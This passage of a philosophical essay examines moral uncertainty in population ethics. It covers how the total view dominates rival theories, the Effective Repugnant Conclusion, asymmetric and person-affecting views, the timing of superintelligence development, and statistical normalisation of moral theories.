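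My Favourite Theory avoids the problem because it ignores the stakes on every view except the most probable one, so the essay goes too far in claiming that no theory of moral uncertainty does. But Cowen's dilemma explains the limit result. The total view places no limit on the value of extra people, while the rivals that Greaves and Ord consider ignore extra people or cap their value. Rozendal's *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (2019) makes the more general point that unbounded moral theories overwhelm the others when populations are large. Incomparability would stop the total view from dominating, but it might also leave someone with no answer about whether to choose Protect.

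A theory that does assign numbers can avoid being dominated only if its opposition to the total view's option also grows without bound. A theory that reversed the sign of every value on the total view would meet this condition, but nobody believes it. In the extinction case, a theory that avoided domination would have to favour Risky more strongly the more future people Risky endangered. Greaves and Ord doubt that any plausible theory does this, apart from some critical-level views. A view that counts future suffering but not future happiness might, however.

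### Credence in several critical levels

The total view is itself a critical-level view, with the level set at zero, and many people will have some credence in higher levels too. Suppose someone has a credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of α. For each added life with well-being w, the two views together contribute

0.4 × w + 0.1 × (w − α) = 0.5 × (w − α/5)

to the expected moral value. This is exactly what a credence of 50% in a single view with a critical level of α/5 would contribute. In general, any number of critical-level views act as one, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. Strictly speaking, it is this merged view that dominates when populations are large, and it coincides with the total view only if the average comes to zero.

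This usually makes little difference. If α is half the present level of well-being, α/5 is a tenth of that level. The colonists in Settle, whose lives are half as good as present ones, would still count for four-fifths as much as on the total view.

The verdict reverses if the merged level is higher than the well-being of the people who would be added. Suppose present lives are at 100, the colonists' lives would be at 50, and someone gives 10% of their credence to the total view and 40% to a critical level of 65. The merged level is then 52, so each colonist counts as a loss of 2. On the merged view Settle is worth about −400 million, and the large number of colonists now counts decisively against it. The same person should still choose Protect, because the future people it makes more likely to exist would have lives at 100, well above the merged level. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable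 to suppose that in both cases the added people's well-being would be above the average of any plausible critical levels. They accept that the conclusion could change if the extra lives were mediocre, or if someone had a lot of credence in a very high critical level.

The average view may sometimes belong in this calculation too. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study its implications when there is a large "background population" that the choice doesn't affect. This could include past people and animals, or beings on distant planets. In their first example, ten billion people have a welfare level of 1, and the choice is between raising them all to 2 and creating new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, then on the average view the first option is better however many people the second would create, because the second always leaves the average below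 1.5.

If we add a background population of a quadrillion people, also at level 1, raising the ten billion to 2 increases the overall average by about 0.00001, while creating a trillion people at 1.5 increases it by about 0.0005. On the average view, creating the new people is now better, and the benefit is roughly proportional to their number.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background population grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. They argue that the real background population is at least several orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. If they are right, and the views' units are set so that a benefit to a living person counts equally on each, credence in the average view works much like credence in another critical-level view. It can count for or against a larger population,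 depending on how well off the background population is. Once the number of people affected is no longer small compared with the background population, the stakes on the average view level off again, so Greaves and Ord's limit result still holds. But in realistic cases the average view may counteract the total view more than the limit result suggests.

### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

If the total view can dominate at any credence, someone who is uncertain might also have to accept its least attractive implication. Greaves and Ord use the term "effective axiology" for the ranking that should guide someone who is uncertain. On their approach, this is the ranking by expected moral value. The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population, however large and happy, the effective axiology ranks some other population higher even though nobody in it has a life more than barely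 worth living.

Suppose someone has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and scales the two views to match at a population of ten billion. They compare ten billion people at welfare level 100 with a larger population at level 1. On the total view alone, the second population is better once it has more than a trillion people. This person has to prefer it once it has more than about 99 trillion, even though they are almost certain that it is much worse.

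The result is slightly weaker for someone who also has credence in a positive critical level. Lives barely worth living are then below the merged level, so adding them makes the outcome worse. This leads to the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, there is a better-ranked one in which nobody's life is more than barely above the merged level. Greaves and Ord doubt that this weaker conclusion will satisfy many critics. If most of someone's credence in critical-level views goes to the total view, the merged level is close to zero, and a high level has its own problems.

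Greaves and Ord think the effective version of the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept than the original. Most rival views rank the happy population higher, but only by a modest amount, whereas on the total view a sufficiently large population of lives barely worth living is better by an enormous amount. Someone can therefore think the larger population is probably worse and still have a reason to rank it higher, just as a driver who doesn't expect to crash has a reason to wear a seatbelt. This explains how the effective version could be right, but Greaves and Ord expect that many people who reject the original will find it hard to believe too. Real populations may be too small for domination to occur, but that doesn't help, because the Repugnant Conclusion has always been about populations of any size.

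### Insurance or Pascal's mugging?

Some people will conclude that maximising expected moral value must be the wrong rule. Greaves and Ord agree that domination is sometimes a good reason to think so. Someone might have a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good, and be more than 99.9999% sure that it is extremely bad. If a rule lets the minuscule credence determine what that person should do, that counts against the rule.

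The same problem arises without any moral uncertainty. In Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of utility you name. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you have any credence that he isn't, he can promise enough utility that handing over the wallet has positive expected value. Most people think it would be foolish to hand it over, so maximizing expected value seems to lead to the wrong choice when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous.

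On the other hand, expected value explains well why people insure their homes even though the chance of a claim is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord infer that any change to the theory should affect only the extreme cases. They conclude that domination in their three population-ethics choices is more like home insurance than Pascal's mugging. The total view is a leading position in the field, so an honest inquirer's credence in it and its critical-level relatives should probably be at least 1%. It also doesn't recommend anything abhorrent in these cases, since most people already think that human extinction would be very bad and that settling space would be at worst neutral.

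This argument is stronger for Settle than for Protect. A credence of 1% is a million times the threshold for Settle but exactly the threshold for Protect, so at the lowest credence that Greaves and Ord consider reasonable, Protect only breaks even. Protect also has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, and at a credence of 1%, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the people it would save count at all. The chance that the sacrifice achieves anything that matters is therefore 1 in 10 million, which makes Protect much less like home insurance than the 1% credence alone would make it.

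People take precautions against risks that small, such as wearing a seatbelt on a short drive. Seatbelts do good over many journeys because some drivers will crash. Repeating Protect doesn't help in the same way, because if future people don't count, they don't count in any of the repetitions, and none of the sacrifices does any good.

The Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion looks much more like the mugging. It holds at any credence above zero, and most people find its recommendation repugnant. Greaves and Ord find it much more plausible that this result refutes expected moral value, though they think it supports only a limited repair, which would probably leave their other results intact. They also say it would not be unreasonable to reject the rule because of the ordinary cases alone, though doing so raises a serious question about what should replace it.

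### Replies that change the rule

Later critics have mostly accepted the arithmetic but questioned the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the rule inherits the problem of fanaticism from expected value theory, which lets very small probabilities of very large values settle decisions. One defence is to borrow whatever solution decision theorists find for the original problem. Baker considers several candidates, including capping value and giving up risk neutrality, and doubts that this defence works. He also rejects normalising the theories as a solution. If his doubts are justified, the limited repair that Greaves and Ord hope for may be hard to find.

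Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a different fix. He attributes domination, which he calls "swamping", to taking values directly from the moral theories. Decision theory normally uses the strength of a person's own desires, so Makins would have people ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true, and weight the answers by their credence in each theory. On the total view, the gain from Settle is about 100 million times the loss to the present generation. But someone who imagines that the total view is true might want the colonies only 20 times as much as they would want to avoid that loss if presentism were true. The threshold credence for Settle would then be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

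The proposal keeps some sensitivity to stakes without letting an extreme theory determine every choice. It also removes the need to compare units of value across theories, although people still have to compare their desires under different suppositions. But it helps only those whose desires don't grow in proportion to the moral stakes. Makins accepts that swamping will return for anyone who would care about the colonies as much as they should according to the total view. He doesn't regard this as a problem, since someone with such extreme desires should expect them to affect their decisions. Still, many people who worry about domination want to find out what would be best, and being told that they may care less about it is unlikely to reassure them.

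In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) recommends worldview diversification, which means dividing effort or money among several moral outlooks so that none gets everything. He presents this as advice for imperfect people and institutions, and distinguishes it from the question of what would be right in ideal theory. Someone could therefore accept everything Greaves and Ord prove and still decline to put all their resources into Settle.

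## Person-affecting views and cases that resist domination

The total view dominates presentism and necessitarianism because its stakes grow with the number of future people and theirs don't. Some person-affecting views are harder to outweigh. If a view gives no weight to future happiness but some to future misery, its stakes grow with the population too. And even on a view that gives no weight to future people, a great deal may be at stake when a choice could extend or end the lives of everyone alive now.

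### Counting misery but not happiness

Many people who are neutral about making happy people are not neutral about making miserable ones. If a couple knew that their child would live a short life in constant pain, that would be a strong reason not to have the child. Yet the prospect of a happy child seems to many people to give the couple no matching reason to have one. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. The strict asymmetric view fits it by counting living people in full, and future people only if their lives are worse than no life at all:

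V(X) = the sum of w over everyone in X who exists now + the sum of w over future people in X with w below zero

Suppose nine in ten future lives have a well-being of +1, and the tenth is as bad as the others are good, at −1. The average future life is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 on the total view and −0.1 on the strict asymmetric view. If someone has a credence of p in the total view and gives the rest to the asymmetric view, a larger future population has the higher expected moral value when

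p × 0.8 > (1 − p) × 0.1, or p > 1/9

Making the population a million times larger multiplies both sides by a million, so the threshold stays at about 11%. Protect's expected gain of 100 units becomes +80 on the total view and −10 on the asymmetric view. The present generation loses 1 unit, which lowers these values to +79 and −11 and raises the threshold to about 12%. If the rest of the credence went to presentism instead, the threshold would be 1.25%.

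The threshold equals the total badness of the bad lives divided by the total goodness of the good ones. It therefore depends heavily on what the future is like:

| Share of future lives that are bad | Average life on the total view | Average life on the strict asymmetric view | Threshold credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.98 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | +0.8 | −0.1 | 11% |
| 25% | +0.5 | −0.25 | 33% |
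| 40% | +0.2 | −0.4 | 67% |

The severity of bad lives affects the threshold as much as their frequency. If only 1% of lives are bad, but each is ten times as bad as a good life is good, the threshold is about 10%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common bad lives are or how bad they are. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that non-human animals have always made up the vast majority of beings with moral status. Including them could give a very different share of bad lives than counting only humans.

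Presentism can still make no difference to the decision when the population is large. Suppose someone gives 88% of their credence to presentism, 10% to the strict asymmetric view and 2% to the total view. For each future life, the total view adds 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 to the expected value and the asymmetric view subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a larger population is better. With only 1% credence in the total view, a larger population would be worse. A larger population is better whenever credence in the total view is more than an eighth of credence in the asymmetric view. Someone with 10% credence in the total view would need more than 80% in the strict asymmetric view to reverse the verdict.

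### Giving happiness some weight

Few people think that future misery counts in full and future happiness counts for nothing, since this implies that extinction would be good if even one future life were going to be bad. Rozendal sets this view aside for roughly that reason and concentrates on moderate asymmetric views, which give happiness some weight but less than misery. He argues that these views meet Greaves and Ord's condition for avoiding domination, because the badness they assign to a large population can grow without bound.

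In one of Rozendal's examples, the future contains 10²¹ good lives at +1,000 and half as many bad lives at −1,000. In units of 10²⁴, this future is worth 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 on the total view and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on a view that gives happiness a tenth of the weight of misery. The two views disagree about whether extinction would be worse exactly when the good lives add up to more than the bad ones but less than ten times as much.

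The threshold credence again depends on the exchange rate. If the moderate view gives misery the same weight as the total view does and discounts happiness, the threshold is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If it instead gives happiness the same weight as the total view does and gives misery ten times the weight, its verdict becomes −4 and the threshold rises to about 89%. Rozendal doesn't think either way of matching the views is clearly right.

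Matching the units on living people can sometimes settle this. If the moderate view discounts happiness only in lives that have yet to begin, it agrees with the total view about living people. If it also treats misery in a new life like equal misery in an existing one, the lower threshold is correct. But someone might hold that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness for everyone, including people alive now. That view disagrees with the total view about living people as well, so their well-being no longer provides an obvious common unit.

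Rozendal also considers the worry that a simple sum can't resolve a disagreement so large that the same future may be close to utopia on the total view and close to the worst possible outcome on the asymmetric view. He replies that any cut-off for "too large" would be arbitrary, and that the worry probably reflects a tendency to treat all very large numbers as alike. If one act is as bad as 10²³ deaths on one theory, and the alternative is as bad as 10²⁴ deaths on another, the difference is 900 sextillion deaths. This reply works if the two theories' units are known to match, but in a close case a modest error in the exchange rate between them could reverse the verdict.

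### Can good lives make up for bad ones?

One can accept the procreation asymmetry without accepting the strict view. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) describes a choice between leaving Adam alone with a good life and adding three more people without making him worse off. Eve and Cain would have good lives, but Abel's would be slightly bad. If only complaints matter, it would be wrong to add them, because Abel could complain about existing and nobody could complain about being left out. Adam represents the present generation, and some future lives are bound to be bad, so the same reasoning seems to favour extinction.

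Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He draws on Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require anyone to create them, but they may justify accepting that Abel's life will be bad. Mogensen also argues that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that creating people is bad or wrong.

One of the theories Thomas develops makes this exact for choices between two options. It adds up three things:

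- the effect on people who exist under both options
- the effect on the others, as far as their numbers match, even if they are different people under each option
- the well-being of any surplus people, but only if it is bad overall

Under risk, the theory uses expected numbers of people and expected total well-being. In the example with one bad life in ten, the surplus people average +0.8, so the theory gives them no weight. It then opposes Protect only because Protect makes living people worse off, and the total view dominates it as easily as it dominates presentism. The result is the same if there is a one-in-ten chance that every future life would be bad and a nine-in-ten chance that every one would be equally good. The theory's stakes would grow with the number of surplus people only if their expected well-being were negative.

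Resisting domination therefore depends on denying that good lives can fully offset bad ones. Views that deny this also imply that a mostly happy future could be worse than extinction, which is a good reason to give them less credence.

Some choices affect how well future people live without changing how many there are. Thomas's theory and the total view both favour replacing bad lives with an equal number of good ones, even if the choice changes who is born. Thomas expects a great many views to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. A larger population raises the stakes under both Thomas's theory and the total view, but they still agree on what to do.

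### Rankings with gaps or cycles

On Thomas's theory, the present generation ought not to create extra people if doing so would make it any worse off, which he calls the "hard" verdict. On the "soft" verdict, the extra people's good lives could justify the sacrifice, so Keep and Protect would both be permissible. Giving the two options the same value would misrepresent the soft verdict. Suppose giving up 1 unit and giving up 2 units for the same future people are both permissible alternatives to giving up nothing. If permissible meant equally good, the two sacrifices would be equally good, but the smaller one is clearly better. The soft verdict doesn't provide the number needed to calculate expected moral value.

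Views with incomplete rankings have the same problem. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, discusses views that replace the single critical level with a range. On these views, one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every level in the range. Compare one person at 5 with three people at 2. At a critical level of 0, the values are 5 and 6, and at a level of 4, they are 1 and −6. If the range includes both levels, neither population is better and they aren't equally good.

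Suppose the range runs from 0 to 60% of the present level of well-being. Protect is worth +99 at the bottom of the range and +39 at the top, so it is better than Keep. Settle is worth about +10 billion at the bottom and −2 billion at the top, so it is neither better nor worse than Keep. We can combine this with a credence in the total view by calculating the expected value separately at each level. Settle comes out ahead at every level only if the credence in the total view is above one sixth. Below that, the answer depends on the level, and adding more planets doesn't change this because it increases the gain and the loss together.

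Thornley objects that, on views that resist domination in this way, lives with nothing good or bad in them can cancel out real benefits. If the range runs from 0 to 4, a benefit of 10 to living people is an improvement. Adding three people whose lives are at zero makes the combined change worth +10 at the bottom of the range but −2 at the top, so it is no longer better than doing nothing.

In other cases a view can compare every pair of options but fail to rank them all. Under Thomas's theory this can happen with only two people:

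| Option | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | never exists |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 11 | 1 |

The theory favours A over B, because Adam is 1 unit worse off in B and Eve's good life doesn't count. It favours B over C by 14 to 12, since both people exist either way. But it favours C over A, because Adam is better off in C. No three numbers could represent this, since A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Thomas notes that expected utility theory assumes such cycles don't occur, and suggests borrowing from voting theory, where majorities can produce the same pattern.

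We can still weigh the differences pair by pair. B is better than A by 4 on the total view and worse by 1 on Thomas's theory, so a credence above one fifth in the total view makes B better than both alternatives. At lower credences the cycle remains. With a thousand people in Eve's position, a credence above one in 5,000 would be enough. Greaves and Ord's result does not cover cyclic views, but that alone doesn't prevent something very like domination by the total view.

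### When living people have much at stake

In Protect, the present generation risks only 0.1% of its well-being. Developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could put much more at stake for people alive now. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that slow technological progress means an enormous number of lives never come about, but that utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed. A year's delay loses only a millionth of a million-year future, while a catastrophe could lose all of it.

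In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of existing people instead. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If a successful launch would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

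The total view gives a very different answer. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, each survivor would gain ten extra lifetimes, and a catastrophe would prevent 70 trillion future lives. If launching superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it gives living people an expected 72 billion extra lifetimes but prevents an expected 7 trillion future lives. A credence of about 1% in the total view is then enough reason to decide against launching. This assumes that launching is the only extinction risk and that future people would live equally well without superintelligence.

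The two views agree much more often about how long to wait. Suppose 60 million people die each year. A one-year wait deprives them of 600 million extra lifetimes in total. But each percentage point by which the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe gives living people an expected 800 million extra lifetimes, which is 1% of their 80 billion. Waiting a year is therefore better on the person-affecting view if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, and on the total view if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.0009 points.

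| Reduction in risk from a year's delay | Net effect on living people (lifetimes) | Effect on future people (lifetimes) | Credence in the total view needed to favour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +200 million | +700 billion | none: both views favour it |
| 0.5 points | −200 million | +350 billion | 0.06% |
| 0.1 points | −520 million | +70 billion | 0.74% |
| 0.01 points | −592 million | +7 billion | 8.5% |
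| 0.001 points | −599 million | +700 million | 86% |
| 0.0001 points | −600 million | +70 million | neither view favours it |

The threshold of 0.75 points is an average over everyone alive. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year would benefit from the delay only if it cut the risk from the launch by at least about 5 points. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick therefore have an interest in an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour speed.

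His own models also give living people more reason to hurry than these figures do. They represent a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula in his simplest model, the best wait is then about eight months. With an annual death rate of 0.75%, it is about eleven years. Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the eight-month figure depends on far more deaths in the near future than will actually occur.

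Bostrom's more detailed models allow safety to improve at different speeds. He expects the fastest progress just after a system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself, and in many versions the best choice is to pause at that point for months or a few years. While progress is that fast, the total view and the person-affecting view should both favour waiting. They disagree later, once another year of waiting would improve safety by less than 0.75 points.

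Bostrom says the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reply in the paper's online discussion defends studying the person-affecting view separately, because it may be one component of a more plausible ethical view.

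Waiting may also leave humanity exposed to other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the background risk that builds up in the meantime. If other causes add 0.1 points of extinction risk each year that superintelligence would remove, a delay must cut AI risk by slightly more than 0.1 points for even the total view to favour it. In the table's 0.1-point row, the gain to future people would disappear and neither view would favour waiting.

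Larger benefits for living people also make the total view less dominant. The number of extra lifetimes doesn't affect the 0.75-point threshold, because it multiplies both what people lose by dying during the delay and what they lose in a catastrophe, but it does affect how much credence the total view needs to prevail. When a year's delay lowers the risk by 0.1 points, the threshold credence is 0.74% if survivors gain ten lifetimes, 7.4% if they gain a hundred and 74% if they gain a thousand. These figures assume that future people live only one lifetime each. If the same medicine extended their lives as much as ours, the threshold would fall to about 0.07%, whether the gain was ten lifetimes or a thousand.

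## Normalising the views to give them equal influence

The thresholds so far rest on an exchange rate based on the well-being of people alive now, which matters on both views. Statistical normalisation sets the rate without regard to what matters on either view. It rescales the numbers that each view assigns to a set of options so that every view's numbers are equally spread out. The total view can then no longer decide a choice simply because its numbers run into the billions.

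Other views could dominate the total view in the same way. The forum essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a hypothetical view called "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. For a population of 1,000, the multiplier is about 10³⁰¹. Anyone with even a tiny credence in this view would have to follow it in almost every choice about population size, and the total view would lose its influence. Hardly anyone would take exponential utilitarianism seriously, but the example shows that, without normalisation, the view whose values grow fastest gets most of the influence.

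### Measuring the spread

Range normalisation divides a view's values by the gap between its best and worst options:

V*(X) = V(X) / (highest V − lowest V)

Ted Lockhart proposed this method for moral theories in 2000, and economists know a similar rule for comparing people's preferences as the zero-one rule. Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation instead:

V*(X) = (V(X) − m) / σ, where σ = √(the average of (V(X) − m)² over the options)

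Here m is the mean of the view's values. Subtracting it does not affect the choice, because it shifts every option's value by the same amount. The method takes its name from the variance, σ², which is the same for every view once the standard deviations are equal.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord introduced variance normalisation for moral theories, along with two related methods, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). One of the related methods divides by the average gap between two options, and the other by the average distance from the median option. The table applies all four methods to the choice between Keep, Protect and Settle, which are worth 0, −1 and −100 on the person-affecting view and 0, +99 and about +10¹⁰ on the total view.

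| Method | Measure of spread | Person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst | 100 | 10 billion |
| Variance | Standard deviation | 46.9 | 4.71 billion |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two different options | 66.7 | 6.67 billion |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median option | 33.3 | 3.33 billion |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the exchange rate k, which is about 100 million for every method here. A view that ranks all options equally has no spread to divide by, but it doesn't affect the choice anyway.

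### The idea of equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these methods by the principle of equal say, which holds that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the person does. They illustrate it with the average and total views. Matching the units in a world of one person looks partisan, because the total view then decides almost every real choice about population size, as in Hedden's example. Matching them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people is just as partisan towards the average view, because one average-view unit is then worth 10¹⁰⁰ total-view units.

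For Hedden's policy of quadrupling the population and halving average happiness, the loss on the average view would then count for 5 × 10⁹⁹ × x and the gain on the total view for 6 billion × x, where x is present average happiness. The policy would be worth adopting only for someone who thought the total view at least about 10⁹⁰ times as likely as the average view.

Andrew Sepielli has objected to giving theories equal influence for the sake of fairness, arguing that we owe fairness to people, not theories. If little is at stake on some theory, the calculation should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the principle of equal influence is any guide to how much is really at stake. But they think it could still be useful if the theories have no common scale and some neutral way of combining them is necessary, or if they have one but using it would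 give too much power to theories on which nearly everything is enormously important.

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation only for theories with no common scale. They think the total view and a person-affecting view do have one, so they wouldn't normalise this pair. Someone who normalises them anyway is limiting the total view's influence by setting aside an exchange rate that seems correct.

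### Test cases for the methods

Sepielli also thought the range was an arbitrary choice, since one could instead equalise the gap between the best option and the mean. Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparisons between people, where one could equally well use the gap between the mean and the worst option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that both alternatives treat mirror-image theories differently.

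Suppose there are ten options. One theory values nine of them at 0 and the tenth at −10, and a second theory values nine of them at 0 and the tenth at +10. The means are −1 and +1, so the gap between the best option and the mean is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second. If these gaps are equalised, a difference of 10 on the first theory counts nine times as much as a difference of 10 on the second, although the two theories are mirror images. Sen's alternative has the opposite bias. All four methods in the table treat the two theories alike.

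Range normalisation does badly in another case. Someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value is limited to that of ten billion happy lives at most and ten billion lives of agony at worst. They have 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to their door, and lying would save their family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so they shouldn't lie, even if their credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

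The absolutist theory gets so much influence under range normalisation because it puts almost every option at one end of its range or the other. On the utilitarian theory, nearly all options lie close together and only a few are extreme, so dividing by the range makes ordinary differences tiny. The standard deviation depends on where all the options lie, so dividing by it gives the absolutist theory less influence than dividing by the range. Mean difference and median deviation improve on the range in the same way, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think that intuitions about cases can decide among the three.

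### Distance from indifference

The first formal argument for variance treats a theory as a point in space, with one axis for each option. The person-affecting view's values for Keep, Protect and Settle put it at the point (0, −1, −100). Theories on which all three options are equally good have no influence on the choice, and they lie on the line where the three coordinates are equal. Shrinking all of a theory's values moves it towards this line and weakens its influence. A theory's influence is therefore measured by its distance from the line, and theories have equal influence when they are all at the same distance.

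The closest point on the line has the theory's mean value, −33.7, as each of its coordinates. The distance to it is

√(33.7² + 32.7² + 66.3²) = 81.2

which is √3 times the standard deviation of 46.9. With n options, the distance is always √n times the standard deviation. (The paper's appendix says that the two are equal, but the missing factor is the same for every theory that ranks the same options, so it doesn't affect the argument.) Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations.

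This assumes straight-line distance. If we instead add up the distances along the three axes, the closest indifferent point is at the median, −1, and the total is 1 + 0 + 99 = 100. Equalising that total gives the median-deviation method. If we count only the largest distance along any axis, the closest indifferent point is at −50 and the distance is half the range, so equalising it gives range normalisation.

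Straight-line distance is the only one of the three that treats all directions in the space alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this makes it natural, but admit that it isn't obviously the right measure for moral theories, so the argument by itself only reduces the number of options.

### Voting power

In the second argument, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare theories to voters. A voter's power is the chance that their vote decides an election when every combination of other votes is equally likely. For theories, they start from near-complete ignorance about how someone's credence is distributed, add a very small amount of credence, ε, to one theory, and ask how likely this is to change the choice.

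If two options differ in value by d on the theory in question, the extra credence ε shifts the comparison between them by about ε × d. This changes the outcome only if the other theories had put the option this theory ranks lower ahead by less than that amount. For a very small ε, the chance of this is proportional to d. A theory's average chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to the average difference in value between its options, and equalising that chance across theories leads to the mean-difference method.

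But a theory's influence also depends on how much the choices it decides matter by its own standards. On utilitarianism, deciding whether a million people die matters far more than deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin. Suppose a theory rates one option better than another by d. The chance that a little extra credence in the theory changes the choice between them is proportional to d, and the change is an improvement of d by the theory's standards, so the expected gain is proportional to d². The average of d² over pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the values the theory assigns to the options. To make each extra bit of credence produce the same expected gain for every theory, we have to equalise these variances.

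Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find the second measure of voting power more natural. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best of the statistical methods, because it is the only one that both arguments can support. Their proof needs some strong assumptions about ignorance, including that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. Real options tend to come in groups. For example, a government that can choose Settle can probably choose cheaper space programmes too.

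### Normalising within a single choice

Narrow normalisation rescales the views separately for each choice, using only the options available in it. Greaves and Ord omit their calculations for normalised views because they consider them messy and not very illuminating, so the figures for Keep, Protect and Settle from here on are illustrations.

With only two options, narrow normalisation makes the gap between them the same size on every view. This removes any difference in stakes, so the option backed by more credence wins. Protect and Settle each beat Keep if credence in the total view is above 50%, even though far more is at stake with Settle.

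With two views, narrow normalisation gives the same result as My Favourite Theory, but with more views the two rules can give different results. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view, 30% in presentism and 30% in necessitarianism. My Favourite Theory follows the total view and chooses Protect. Narrow normalisation chooses Keep, because presentism and necessitarianism both favour it and together have 60% of the credence.

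With all three options available, range normalisation gives these values:

| Option | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Protect | +0.0000000099 | −0.01 |
| Settle | +1 | −1 |

Under range normalisation, Settle beats Keep at a credence of 50% in the total view. Protect beats Keep only at a credence of over 99.9999%, or odds better than about a million to one. Variance normalisation gives almost the same thresholds, 50.1% for Settle and over 99.9999% for Protect. The other two methods give exactly the same thresholds as range normalisation, because with three options one method's measure of spread is always two-thirds of the range and the other's is always one-third.

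Protect does not come first in the three-way choice under any normalisation. On the total view, Settle gains 100 million units for every unit that living people give up, whereas Protect gains only 99. So at any exchange rate, someone with enough credence in the total view to prefer Protect to Keep should prefer Settle to both.

Normalisation does change how Protect compares with Keep, and the result depends on the third option. Suppose this option is a medical advance that gives living people another 1,000 units, doubling their lifetime well-being, and does not affect future people. The advance is worth +1,000 on both views, so the two views have almost equal ranges and the exchange rate is close to 1.

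| Third option | Exchange rate (k) | Credence in the total view needed to rank Protect above Keep |
|---|---|---|
| The medical advance | about 1 | 1% |
| None | 99 | 50% |
| Settle | 100 million | over 99.9999% |

Protect and Keep are the same in both rows. Someone with a credence of 60% in the total view should prefer Protect to Keep when those are the only options, but should prefer Keep to Protect when Settle is also available. Making Settle more attractive also counts against Protect. With ten times as many colonies, the threshold for Settle would still be 50%, but Protect would require odds of ten million to one in favour of the total view.

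### Normalising across many choices

Broad normalisation rescales each view only once, using all the choices the person might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it partly because narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. Their more important reason is that a method should allow some choices to matter more than others on the same view. Whether to tell a lie may matter very little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kant's ethics, and narrow normalisation can't represent this difference.

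Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose broad normalisation, which averages the variance within each choice over all the choices someone might face, weighting each choice by how likely the person is to face it. The weights come from the person's fundamental prior, meaning their credences before they have any evidence. If the weights came from current credences, the exchange rate would change whenever the person learned something about their future options. But people with different priors can have different exchange rates. Broad normalisation is also very hard to apply, because nobody knows how all possible options are distributed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they are trying to say what makes a choice correct, and they leave open what procedure people should follow.

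Let r be the total view's overall standard deviation divided by the person-affecting view's, with both in units that give a living person's well-being the same value on the two views. Normalisation then sets k equal to r. With the earlier formula for the threshold, the total view's option wins when

Protect against Keep: p/(1 − p) > r/99

Settle against Keep: p/(1 − p) > r/10⁸

| r | Credence needed for Protect | Credence needed for Settle |
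|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 99 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 1% |
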